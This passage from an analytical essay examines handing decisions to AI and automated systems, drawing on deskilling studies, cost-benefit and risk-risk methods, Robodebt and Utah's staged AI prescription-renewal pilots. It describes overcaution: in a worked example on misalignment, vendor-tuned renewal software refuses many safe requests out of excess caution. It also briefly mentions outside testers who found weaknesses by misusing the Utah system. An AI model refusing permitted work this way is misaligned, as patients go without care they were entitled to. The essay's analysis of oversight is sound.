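The formula also works for errors. In the earlier example, doctors made five harmful errors per 1,000 renewals and the software made three. If doctors who had come to rely on the software made ten per 1,000 without it, the gain would disappear once they handled 29% (2 ÷ 7) of renewals unaided.

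However, the formula treats *h₁* as fixed, and unaided skill probably depends on how much unaided practice people get. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their later examinations without AI. Doctors who did only 1% without it might fall well below 22.4%, so the Polish data are least informative about the cases where the formula looks most reassuring.

Performance with AI also depends on human skill, because the doctor has to steer the camera to the growth before the software can mark it, and then has to recognise false alarms. If fading skill lowered the assisted rate from 32.4% to 30.4%, the break-even share would drop from 40% to 25%. If new doctors who trained with AI found adenomas in only 18% of examinations without it, the share would be 28% even if the assisted rate stayed at 32.4%.

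An average also doesn't show which cases people handle alone. If the software leaves doctors the hardest cases, the loss falls on the patients who most need a skilled doctor. If it fails in every hospital on the same day, the loss falls on patients who have nowhere else to go. The formula also counts every adenoma equally. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra growths that AI finds are tiny, and doctors who use it also remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

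### Testing people with the AI off

An organisation has to measure *h₀* before it introduces the AI, or it can't use the formula. Afterwards, even people's performance on days without AI may no longer show how well they used to work.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose repeating the measurement at intervals with the AI off. They define a "Human Cognitive Drift Rate" as the change in unaided performance divided by the time between two tests:

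drift = (Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

Here Q is any suitable measure of performance, such as the share of correct decisions. Di Santi and Florida propose that organisations improve the joint performance of people and AI only while drift stays at or above zero. They have tested the idea only in a computer simulation, and the limit seems too strict as a general rule, since it would have stopped surgeons from giving up some skill in open surgery to adopt better techniques. It makes more sense for skills that people would need if the AI failed or that they use to check it.

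A fall in unaided skill isn't proof that the AI caused it, as the Polish study shows. The Veterans study is better designed to test the cause, because it compared hospitals that received the AI with others over the same period. If both groups also did some examinations without the AI, researchers could see whether unaided skill fell further where doctors had been using it.

Asking staff whether their skills have declined is no substitute for measuring those skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This shows that the worry is widespread, but the students' failure to notice their own loss suggests that people are bad at judging changes in their skills.

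The tests also have to be large enough to detect a decline. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, at the usual 5% significance level. The 19 Polish doctors did 795 in the three months before the AI arrived, or about 42 each. A group of clinics can therefore track its doctors as a whole, but it can rarely tell from ordinary cases which doctor is losing the skill. To find out, a hospital could show every doctor the same recorded examinations, in which a panel has already identified the growths. A clinic could do the same with old renewal requests, including a few in which another hospital had stopped the drug.

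## Weighing the benefits against the new problems

A clinic may know how often its doctors and its software make mistakes, how well they work together and how quickly the doctors' skills fade, but it still has to decide whether the handover is an improvement overall. Faster renewals may come with new kinds of error, leaks of private records or dependence on one vendor, and some of these problems will affect people who had no say in the change. Economists, lawyers and governments have several methods for making this judgement, most of them older than the AI systems involved.

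### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a change gains with what it costs, in money. The analyst works out what would happen without the change, lists the differences, puts a price on each and adds them up. Effects in later years count for less:

net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. A positive total favours the change. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required federal agencies to analyse major regulations in roughly this way.

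Economists price a risk of death by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death.

Suppose a group of clinics handles 100,000 renewals a year. At the error rates in the earlier example, software would prevent 200 harmful errors a year. If preventing each one is worth $5,000, the benefit is $1 million. The software also saves $500,000 of doctors' time and costs $800,000 a year, so the net benefit is $700,000 a year.

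Now suppose that a bad update could make the software renew a dangerous drug for thousands of patients, at a cost of $60 million. Analysts multiply such a loss by its probability. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is $600,000 and the software is still worth having, but at 2% the expected loss rises to $1.2 million and it no longer is.

Nobody has good data on that probability. The clinics can still calculate the break-even point, about 1.2% a year, and ask engineers and insurers whether the real probability is likely to be higher or lower. This seems better than inventing a figure.

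The method has trouble with anything that lacks a price. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that pricing life and health hides moral choices inside technical ones, and that effects without a price tend to drop out of the analysis. For example, an analysis would probably mention Susienka's claim that a defendant deserves a human decision but leave it out of the calculation.

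The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A change passes if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners never compensate the losers. Analysts can give extra weight to poor people's losses, but the size of that weight is another value judgement.

### Counting the risks that a remedy creates

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener pointed out that measures against one risk often create others. They called the original danger the "target risk" and the new ones "countervailing risks", and sorted the new ones by whether the harm and the victims stay the same. For software that renews prescriptions, the four types might be:

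| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Offset: the software misses drug interactions that the patient's doctor used to catch | Transfer: errors fall for most patients but rise for those with few tests on file |
| **Different kind of harm** | Substitution: patients get their tablets on time, but hackers steal their records | Transformation: strangers use false accounts to obtain addictive drugs |

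Graham and Wiener compare risks by their probability and severity, the number of people affected, the strength of the evidence, who bears them and when. The risks don't need a common unit, so an injury and a stolen record can be listed separately. An uncertain risk can be included with a note that the evidence is weak. They also recommend looking for an option that lowers both the old and new risks. For instance, if the software asked every patient about recent hospital stays, the clinic could have quick renewals and fewer unsafe ones.

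The list has no natural end, so opponents of a proposal can always add another speculative harm. Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that analysts who used this method looked hard for harmful side effects of regulation and mostly ignored helpful ones. The same could happen with AI. Software that reads a patient's record to renew one drug may also flag an overdue kidney test, and that benefit belongs on the list too.

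Someone still has to weigh the items against one another, as in the earlier example of misses and false alarms, but the method makes that person less likely to forget an item.

### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle concerns harms that nobody has yet proved. In its mild form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and activists in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Wang and colleagues likewise put it on whoever wants to use predictive optimisation.

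Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing is risky too. Blocking the renewal software would leave patients exposed to their doctors' errors, and blocking driverless taxis would leave more drunk drivers on the road. People who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually looked at the risks of only one option.

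The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that the principle should apply only when three conditions hold: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what they can secure safely, and the options they reject have outcomes that nobody could accept. In such cases, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Under that rule, the clinics would reject the software even if the chance of a bad update were one in a billion, because the worst year with it brings a loss of $59.3 million. That would be a mistake, because the software prevents 200 injuries a year and the clinics can estimate most of the risks. They can also limit the worst case by trying each update on a few patients first. The rule is more reasonable for a weapon that selects its own targets, because a failure could start a war and nobody has data on how likely that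 is.

### Technology assessment

A clinic's analysis will mostly cover its own patients. Technology assessment is the study of what else would change if many organisations adopted the same technology. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study such effects, and closed it in 1995 to save money. In its reports, the office usually set out several policies and their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress.

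People assessing AI prescription renewals might ask whether some patients would lose their only regular contact with a doctor, what would happen to pharmacists, and whether drug companies would pay vendors to favour their products. Assessors often handle uncertainty by describing several possible futures instead of predicting one. The Danish Board of Technology also invited panels of ordinary citizens to question experts and write their own conclusions, which brings in concerns that specialists may miss.

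Such studies are slow, and governments can ignore them. A small clinic could not carry one out, so a health ministry or parliament would have to. Timing is also a problem, as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily.

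### Canada's scoring system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires most federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. It is a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. The scoring works like this:

1. The answers about risk earn points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score.
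2. The answers about safeguards, such as consultation, data checks and ways to appeal, earn separate points. A department that gets at least 80% of these may deduct 15% from its raw score.
3. The result puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

Duties are stricter at higher levels. The software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper ones.

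A benefits system with a raw score of 56% would be at level III. If the department has enough safeguards, the score falls to 47.6% (56 × 0.85) and the system drops to level II, where no person has to make the decision. The deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards. But consulting people and documenting the data don't reduce the harm a wrong refusal does to a family, so it seems odd that they can remove the requirement for a person to decide.

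The questionnaire also handles uncertainty poorly, because a guess earns the same points as a well-supported answer. And because it adds the points together, one alarming answer can have little effect on the total when many others are harmless. The formula that Almudi and colleagues built from the Sarewitz-Nelson rules avoids the second problem by multiplying the scores.

The assessment is better at showing how much harm a system could do than whether it would improve on the staff. Its most useful feature may be that departments have to publish the results. Officials may be generous when they assess their own project, but outsiders can read the answers and dispute them.

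### A framework for criminal justice

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) combines several of these methods for American police, courts and prisons. Its process has five phases: defining the problem, classifying the system, buying it, putting it into use and monitoring it. An agency should pause in the first phase if it cannot explain why AI would work better than the alternatives.

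In the second phase, a team screens for six unacceptable features. These include deciding on someone's liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, and undermining legal protections. A "yes" to any of them rules the system out unless the agency can remove the problem. The team then rates the system's risk and its opportunity:

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
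| **Substantial risk** | Go ahead carefully, with extra safeguards | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Go ahead with standard safeguards | Study costs and benefits first |

The Council deliberately made these categories lopsided. On a scale from 1 to 10, a risk of 4 might already count as substantial, and anything that influences bail or sentencing counts as substantial.

The Dane County risk tool is a useful test of the framework. The tool's risk is substantial and it didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, so the county should generally avoid it. Without the framework, a court might have kept the tool because it seemed to do no harm.

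Under the framework, an agency must rate the opportunity as low if the evidence is speculative, so the vendor has to supply proof. A risky new tool with no track record therefore belongs in the "generally avoid" box, but it can't build up a track record if every agency avoids it. Some agency has to run the first trial, preferably without letting the tool's output affect anybody yet.

The Council on Criminal Justice also tells agencies to compare a tool with the best other use of the same money, and to give less weight to the agency's savings when other people bear the consequences of the tool's errors. These instructions are sensible but leave the team much to decide. If the evidence is good but the affected community objects, the team must use its "collective judgment" and record its reasons.

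### How well aligned does the software have to be?

These methods pay little attention to the priorities that a vendor builds into its software. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it makes sense to hand a decision to an AI whose aims differ somewhat from one's own. People already do this with human experts, for instance when they hire a financial adviser who charges more than they would like. The model has three factors:

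- Accuracy is how close the AI's beliefs are to the truth.
- Alignment is how closely its aims match those of the person delegating.
- Reach is the range of options and problems that the AI has access to.

Start with a case in which reach makes no difference, so the person and the AI would face the same mix of problems. For each of them, add up the harm from bad options accepted and the benefit lost from good options refused, weighting each by its probability. The person's own values determine what counts as good or bad. Delegation makes sense if

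expected loss with the AI ≤ expected loss without it

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 renewal requests, of which 950 are safe and 50 are unsafe. It counts a safe renewal as 1 point, an unsafe one as −15 and a refusal, which sends the patient to a doctor, as 0, so it wants to renew whenever the chance of harm is below 1 in 16. The software vendor fears lawsuits and has built the software to treat an unsafe renewal as 99 times as bad as a safe one is good, so the software refuses whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 100.

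The software reads the records better than hurried doctors do, but it turns away some patients whom the clinic would want it to approve:

| | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests approved | Loss by the clinic's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | 25 | 375 |
| Software | 100 | 5 | 175 |
| Software that refuses more safe requests | 350 | 5 | 425 |

The clinic should delegate to the first version of the software, although its priorities are wrong, because its better information saves 300 points (20 fewer unsafe renewals at 15 points each) and its excessive caution loses only 100. The second version differs only in how many safe requests it refuses. That number is above the break-even point of 300, so the clinic should leave the decisions to its doctors.

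The software's reach could also change the answer. If it works all night and attracts people who lie to get addictive drugs, it will receive a worse mix of requests than the doctors did. If it can obtain records from other hospitals, it may have better options than the doctors had. The clinic then has to compare results on two different sets of requests, counting gains as well as losses.

Letting an AI make every decision is much harder to justify. If the AI shares a person's values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues (2021) says that the person must "totally trust" it. For any quantity X and any number t,

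E[X | the AI's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

In words, on learning that the AI expects at least 100 patients to benefit, the person must also expect at least 100.

If the values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter result. Suppose the person learned exactly what the AI believes and wants. The person would then have to agree with its ranking of any two options that they themselves consider unequal. The proof takes any disagreement and builds a decision around it:

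1. Suppose that in some situation the person would prefer option A and the AI would choose option B.
2. Construct a choice between two plans that are identical in all other situations. In this one, the first plan leads to A and the second to B.
3. The AI picks the second plan, so the person would have done better to choose for themselves.
4. Delegation therefore fails for at least one decision, and a policy of delegating every decision has to survive all of them.

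The slightly overcautious software fails this test. If a patient's risk is 3%, the clinic wants to renew and the software refuses. This does little harm across the usual mix of requests, but if all the clinic's patients were like this one, delegating would be the worse choice every time. An organisation should therefore approve software for a particular kind of case, and test it again before using it for another. Good results on blood pressure tablets don't justify letting the same system handle opioids.

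The model assumes that people and AI systems have consistent beliefs and values and always choose what they expect to be best. Current language models don't always behave like that, which makes complete trust even harder to defend. The scoring formula that Herrmann and colleagues offer for comparing different sets of problems can also mislead. In one of their examples, an adviser's judgement is worth about $23 on average to a client and costs her $50, yet they conclude that she should hire him. Comparing average payoffs directly, with all fees included, avoids this mistake.

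### Robodebt: a solution that became a larger problem

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Some people really had been overpaid, often because irregular work makes earnings hard to report. But the process produced hundreds of thousands of debts that the government later had to cancel.

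Robodebt applied a simple automated rule, without machine learning. The computer scientist Anton van den Hengel says in LSJ's *AI doesn't make decisions the real Robodebt culprit* that it was "just computers" applying a bad human decision. He adds that AI would not have made that decision, which seems too generous, because a capable AI system told to apply the same rule could have produced the same false debts. The case is still relevant because officials removed human judgement from a high-stakes decision, and the methods above apply to any kind of software.

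Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay records. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described what replaced this, in an overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023):

1. The system compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared while on benefits.
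2. If the two differed, the government told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, failed to explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the system divided that income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in any fortnight, the system raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

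This invented example, which simplifies the benefit rules, shows the fault. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 in the same fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits and reported this, so she owes nothing.

Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, which makes each benefit payment appear A$425 too high. Over 13 fortnights that adds up to a debt of A$5,525, and the penalty raises it to about A$6,078.

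The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they got help when they needed it. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the Commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings through the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time work, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

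People also had to prove that they didn't owe the money. The government asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and the debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated.

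In the 2015 budget, the government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials had counted 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years and assumed that many would be worth collecting. But a mismatch in the data didn't prove an overpayment, and the old manual reviews had probably already found most of the money. In Herrmann and colleagues' terms, automation extended the government's reach to a much worse set of cases.

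After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the government began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had handled. Newspapers were already reporting obviously false debts and a young man's suicide. The Commission concluded that ministers should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then, but they defended it for almost three more years, until a court case forced them to stop.

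The government has since returned or paid out large sums:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Debts cancelled | A$1,751 million |
| First class action settlement | A$112 million |
| Second class action settlement, 2026 | A$548.5 million |

The government first estimated that it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to refund 721 million in robo debts*. The second settlement includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The first settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the new payments will be tax-free and are due before the end of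 2026.

In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister quotes the Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million in total and A$565 million net. The difference implies that the scheme brought in about A$406 million, less than a quarter of the expected savings. Adding the 2026 settlement raises the net cost to about A$1.1 billion. SBS News puts the total above A$2.4 billion, presumably by including refunds or cancelled debts. Those amounts don't measure what the scheme cost, since the government had no right to most of that money.

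These figures exclude the deaths by suicide and the harm to people who went without food or fell deep into debt. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### When the methods would have caught it

Several of the methods could have exposed the fault before the government sent its first automated letter:

| When | Method | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
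| Late 2014 to early 2015 | Legal screen | The law required actual fortnightly income |
| Early 2015 | Full cost-benefit analysis | Most of the "savings" only moved money from one group to another |
| Early 2015 | Comparison with the human baseline | Averaged debts often differed from those that officers had established |
| During the design | Risk-risk analysis or technology assessment | People who owed nothing would have to disprove old debts |
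| After the 2015 pilots | Burden of proof on the government | Most people didn't respond, so silence was no evidence of a debt |
| Before the launch in September 2016 | Published impact assessment | Outside experts and welfare groups could have seen the rule and objected |

The legal screen was the earliest and cheapest, and it was carried out. In late 2014 the social services department's own lawyers warned that averaging might not be lawful, and a minute to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. By 3 March the formal proposal said no new legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging. Cabinet approved the proposal, which left out the lawyers' warning.

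A budget costing treats every dollar collected as a saving, but a proper cost-benefit analysis doesn't, because the money is only transferred. If the government recovers A$1,000 from someone, taxpayers gain what that person loses. The real benefits are that people pay back what they owe and that fewer cheat, and a false debt provides neither. The costs include staff time, the hours people spend looking for payslips, and distress. An analyst who considered only the effect on the budget would have approved Robodebt, until someone checked the assumptions behind the A$1.7 billion.

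The department could have checked them by applying averaging to thousands of old files in which officers had already established what people owed, then counting the false debts. It could have done this in perhaps a few weeks, without accusing anyone.

Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, which was another warning sign, but nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the national launch. The government raised debts against people who did not respond. Under a precautionary rule, it would have had to show that they really owed the money.

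Canada's assessment would have applied to Robodebt, because its directive covers fixed-rule systems as well as machine learning. The Council on Criminal Justice's framework might have missed Robodebt even if it had covered welfare, because it relies on officials already knowing whether a tool is AI. But Canada's strongest safeguard, a human final decision, would not have helped much, because an official who followed the averaging rule would have calculated the same wrong debt as the computer. People need to check the rule itself as well as each result.

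Independent review can fail too. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the available information. Department staff had contributed a good deal to that report. A tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt, but it didn't publish those decisions, and the department corrected the individual cases but kept using averaging.

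These methods therefore depend on officials being unable to hide a bad answer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals sent to Cabinet include legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and state whether the government's central legal office agrees. It also wanted departments to document the assumptions behind expected savings so that the finance department could test them. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, published rules and algorithms that experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit the systems.

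The Dutch childcare benefits affair did similar damage, and machine learning was part of it. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for closer checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). Officials reviewed these cases without knowing why the model had flagged them. The authority treated many parents as fraudsters over small errors, such as a missing signature, and demanded back the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It wrongly pursued more than 20,000 parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An impact assessment that examined the model's inputs and counted each group's results separately would probably have caught the use of citizenship. But much of the harm came from people's decision to demand full repayment, and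 a fairer model would only have spread that penalty more evenly.

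## Handing over in stages and keeping the power to take back

Anyone writing an impact assessment before a handover has to predict its effects. By the time those effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and workers have trained for it, so changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and researchers call it the Collingridge dilemma.

Leaded petrol shows how long the late stage can last. Fuel companies began adding lead in the 1920s, and carmakers then designed engines that needed the leaded fuel. Removing the lead meant changing refineries, filling stations and cars. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021.

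Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily, and to keep alternatives available. Staged delegation follows that advice. An organisation starts with a few cases and has a person check every one, then reduces the checking as evidence builds up. If something goes wrong early, few people suffer and the old arrangement still exists.

But each stage also makes it harder to go back. Suppose a group of clinics handles 100,000 renewals a year and its doctors spend three minutes on each. That is 5,000 hours, or about three full-time doctors. If the clinics cut those posts in the first year, spend the savings, and find a fault in the third year, they will still have the right to stop the software but nobody to do its work. They should therefore make the changes that are hardest to reverse, such as cutting posts, last. This only helps with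 harms that appear before those changes are made, and a loss of skill may take longer than a 12-month pilot to appear.

### Utah's plan for prescription renewals

In January 2026 a company called Doctronic began handling prescription renewals in Utah with AI. State law lets officials set aside particular rules for one company for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how a renewal works:

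1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label.
2. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any tests the patient should have had.
4. It renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.

The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The monitoring exclusion seems loose, since the 192 drugs include the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and the diabetes drug metformin, and the office's memorandum lists thyroid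 and kidney tests among the results that can inform a renewal.

Doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The software's use is therefore advisory in phase 1 and autonomous from phase 2, with triage in every phase.

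The state has since tightened the plan. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, since 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets would show little about blood thinners. The office also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

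The office says missing a benchmark "stops the advance" to the next phase, but the agreement lists what to measure without giving pass marks. One measure is the share of requests the AI approves, which is an odd test of safety because the AI can raise that share by approving requests it should refuse.

### What the 91% and the 97% measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. News reports give both 91% and 97% for doctors' approval of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare explains the difference: the first doctor to look agreed in 91% of cases, and in 97% either the first doctor or a second one agreed. For every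 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| Doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

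The 97% is the weaker evidence, because a second opinion on disagreements alone can only raise the score. If two doctors each approved 80% of renewals at random, 96% of renewals would get at least one approval. A fairer test would also have a second doctor check a sample of the 655 cases where the first doctor agreed, since some of those agreements may have been mistakes.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they were judging their employer's product. They also judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped the drug, and the database didn't show it, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too, and the case would count as a success.

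The state has started an independent evaluation. In the meantime, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This is more useful than comparing the 91% with a perfect score, because doctors often differ over whether to ask for another test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and with one another, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. But neither rate would reveal a mistake that doctors and the software share.

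About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were still approving every renewal then, so this record reflects the software and the doctors together. A more useful figure for phase 2 is how many of the AI's recommendations would have caused harm if nobody had stopped them. The office says reviewers' disagreements with the AI involved at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, which is reassuring, but the company supplied that analysis. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses.

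The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Putting safety first is sensible, but it means the state could reach phase 3 without knowing whether patients miss fewer tablets.

### The doctors' objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board wrote that each refill needs a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later told ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the state's message was "And no, you don't have a say in it". None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the program was a doctor, though the state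 says several medical professionals reviewed it before launch.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The reply answered the demand for an immediate halt well, since the software couldn't yet renew anything by itself, but it didn't adequately address the worry about phase 2, when that protection ends. The board's claim about outdated treatment also needs to be compared with ordinary practice, in which busy doctors often renew prescriptions with little review. The board's complaint about timing seems the strongest, because objections are easiest to act on before launch. Within weeks of the letter, the office had formed a joint working group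 with the board and proposed stricter rules for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic, partly in response to members' concerns. It could make those changes easily because the pilot was still small.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### How much 250 clean cases can show

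Suppose phase 1 ends without a single serious error in the AI's recommendations. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning about driverless cars applies here too. After n independent cases without a serious error, the highest error rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what different numbers of clean cases would rule out, and how many serious errors could still occur in a million renewals:

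| Clean cases | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per million renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of phase 1) | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 (end of phase 2) | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But a dangerous system can easily pass such a test. If the software made one serious error in every 1,000 renewals, it would have a 78% chance of getting through 250 cases without one, and a 29% chance of getting through all 1,250. It would then harm about 1,000 people in a million renewals.

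Whether 0.24% is good enough depends on how often doctors make serious errors in renewals. If their rate is 0.5%, 1,250 clean cases are decent evidence that the software is safer. If it is 0.01%, the same result is almost no evidence about which is better. Delayed renewals also harm people, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, because many people stop taking their medicines for other reasons.

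The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles, to 2.4% after 250 cases. It also assumes that the cases are independent. The agreement counted patients, but the new rule counts prescriptions, and Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back for a second or third. If 125 people get two prescriptions each, and the software misunderstands a patient's history in the same way both times, the 250 cases provide little more evidence than 125 would.

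Later changes to the software also weaken the evidence. Doctronic's other co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. That might help many patients, but the tuned version would approve cases that the tested version had passed to a doctor, and the earlier results don't cover those. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warns of such "scope creep" because vendors may be able to change a tool significantly without the scrutiny it got at first. A clinic should start a new count after any change that affects which renewals the software approves.

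### From renewals to first prescriptions

By October 2026 Utah had gone beyond renewals. In a pilot with a different company, Nolla Health, AI can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe a cream or gel for it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

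A hundred cases without an error would rule out only error rates above 3%, so this pilot requires less evidence than Doctronic's before the software acts alone, even though diagnosing is harder than renewing a prescription. That may still be reasonable, because the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs, the software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin. The number of cases in a stage should depend on how bad the worst likely error is, and 100 would be far too few for a blood thinner.

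The state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

Utah approved Nolla's pilot less than a year after Doctronic went live, and has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Officials who supervise many pilots will have less time for each, and every company that builds a business on a waiver has a reason to lobby against losing it.

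### Deciding in advance when to stop

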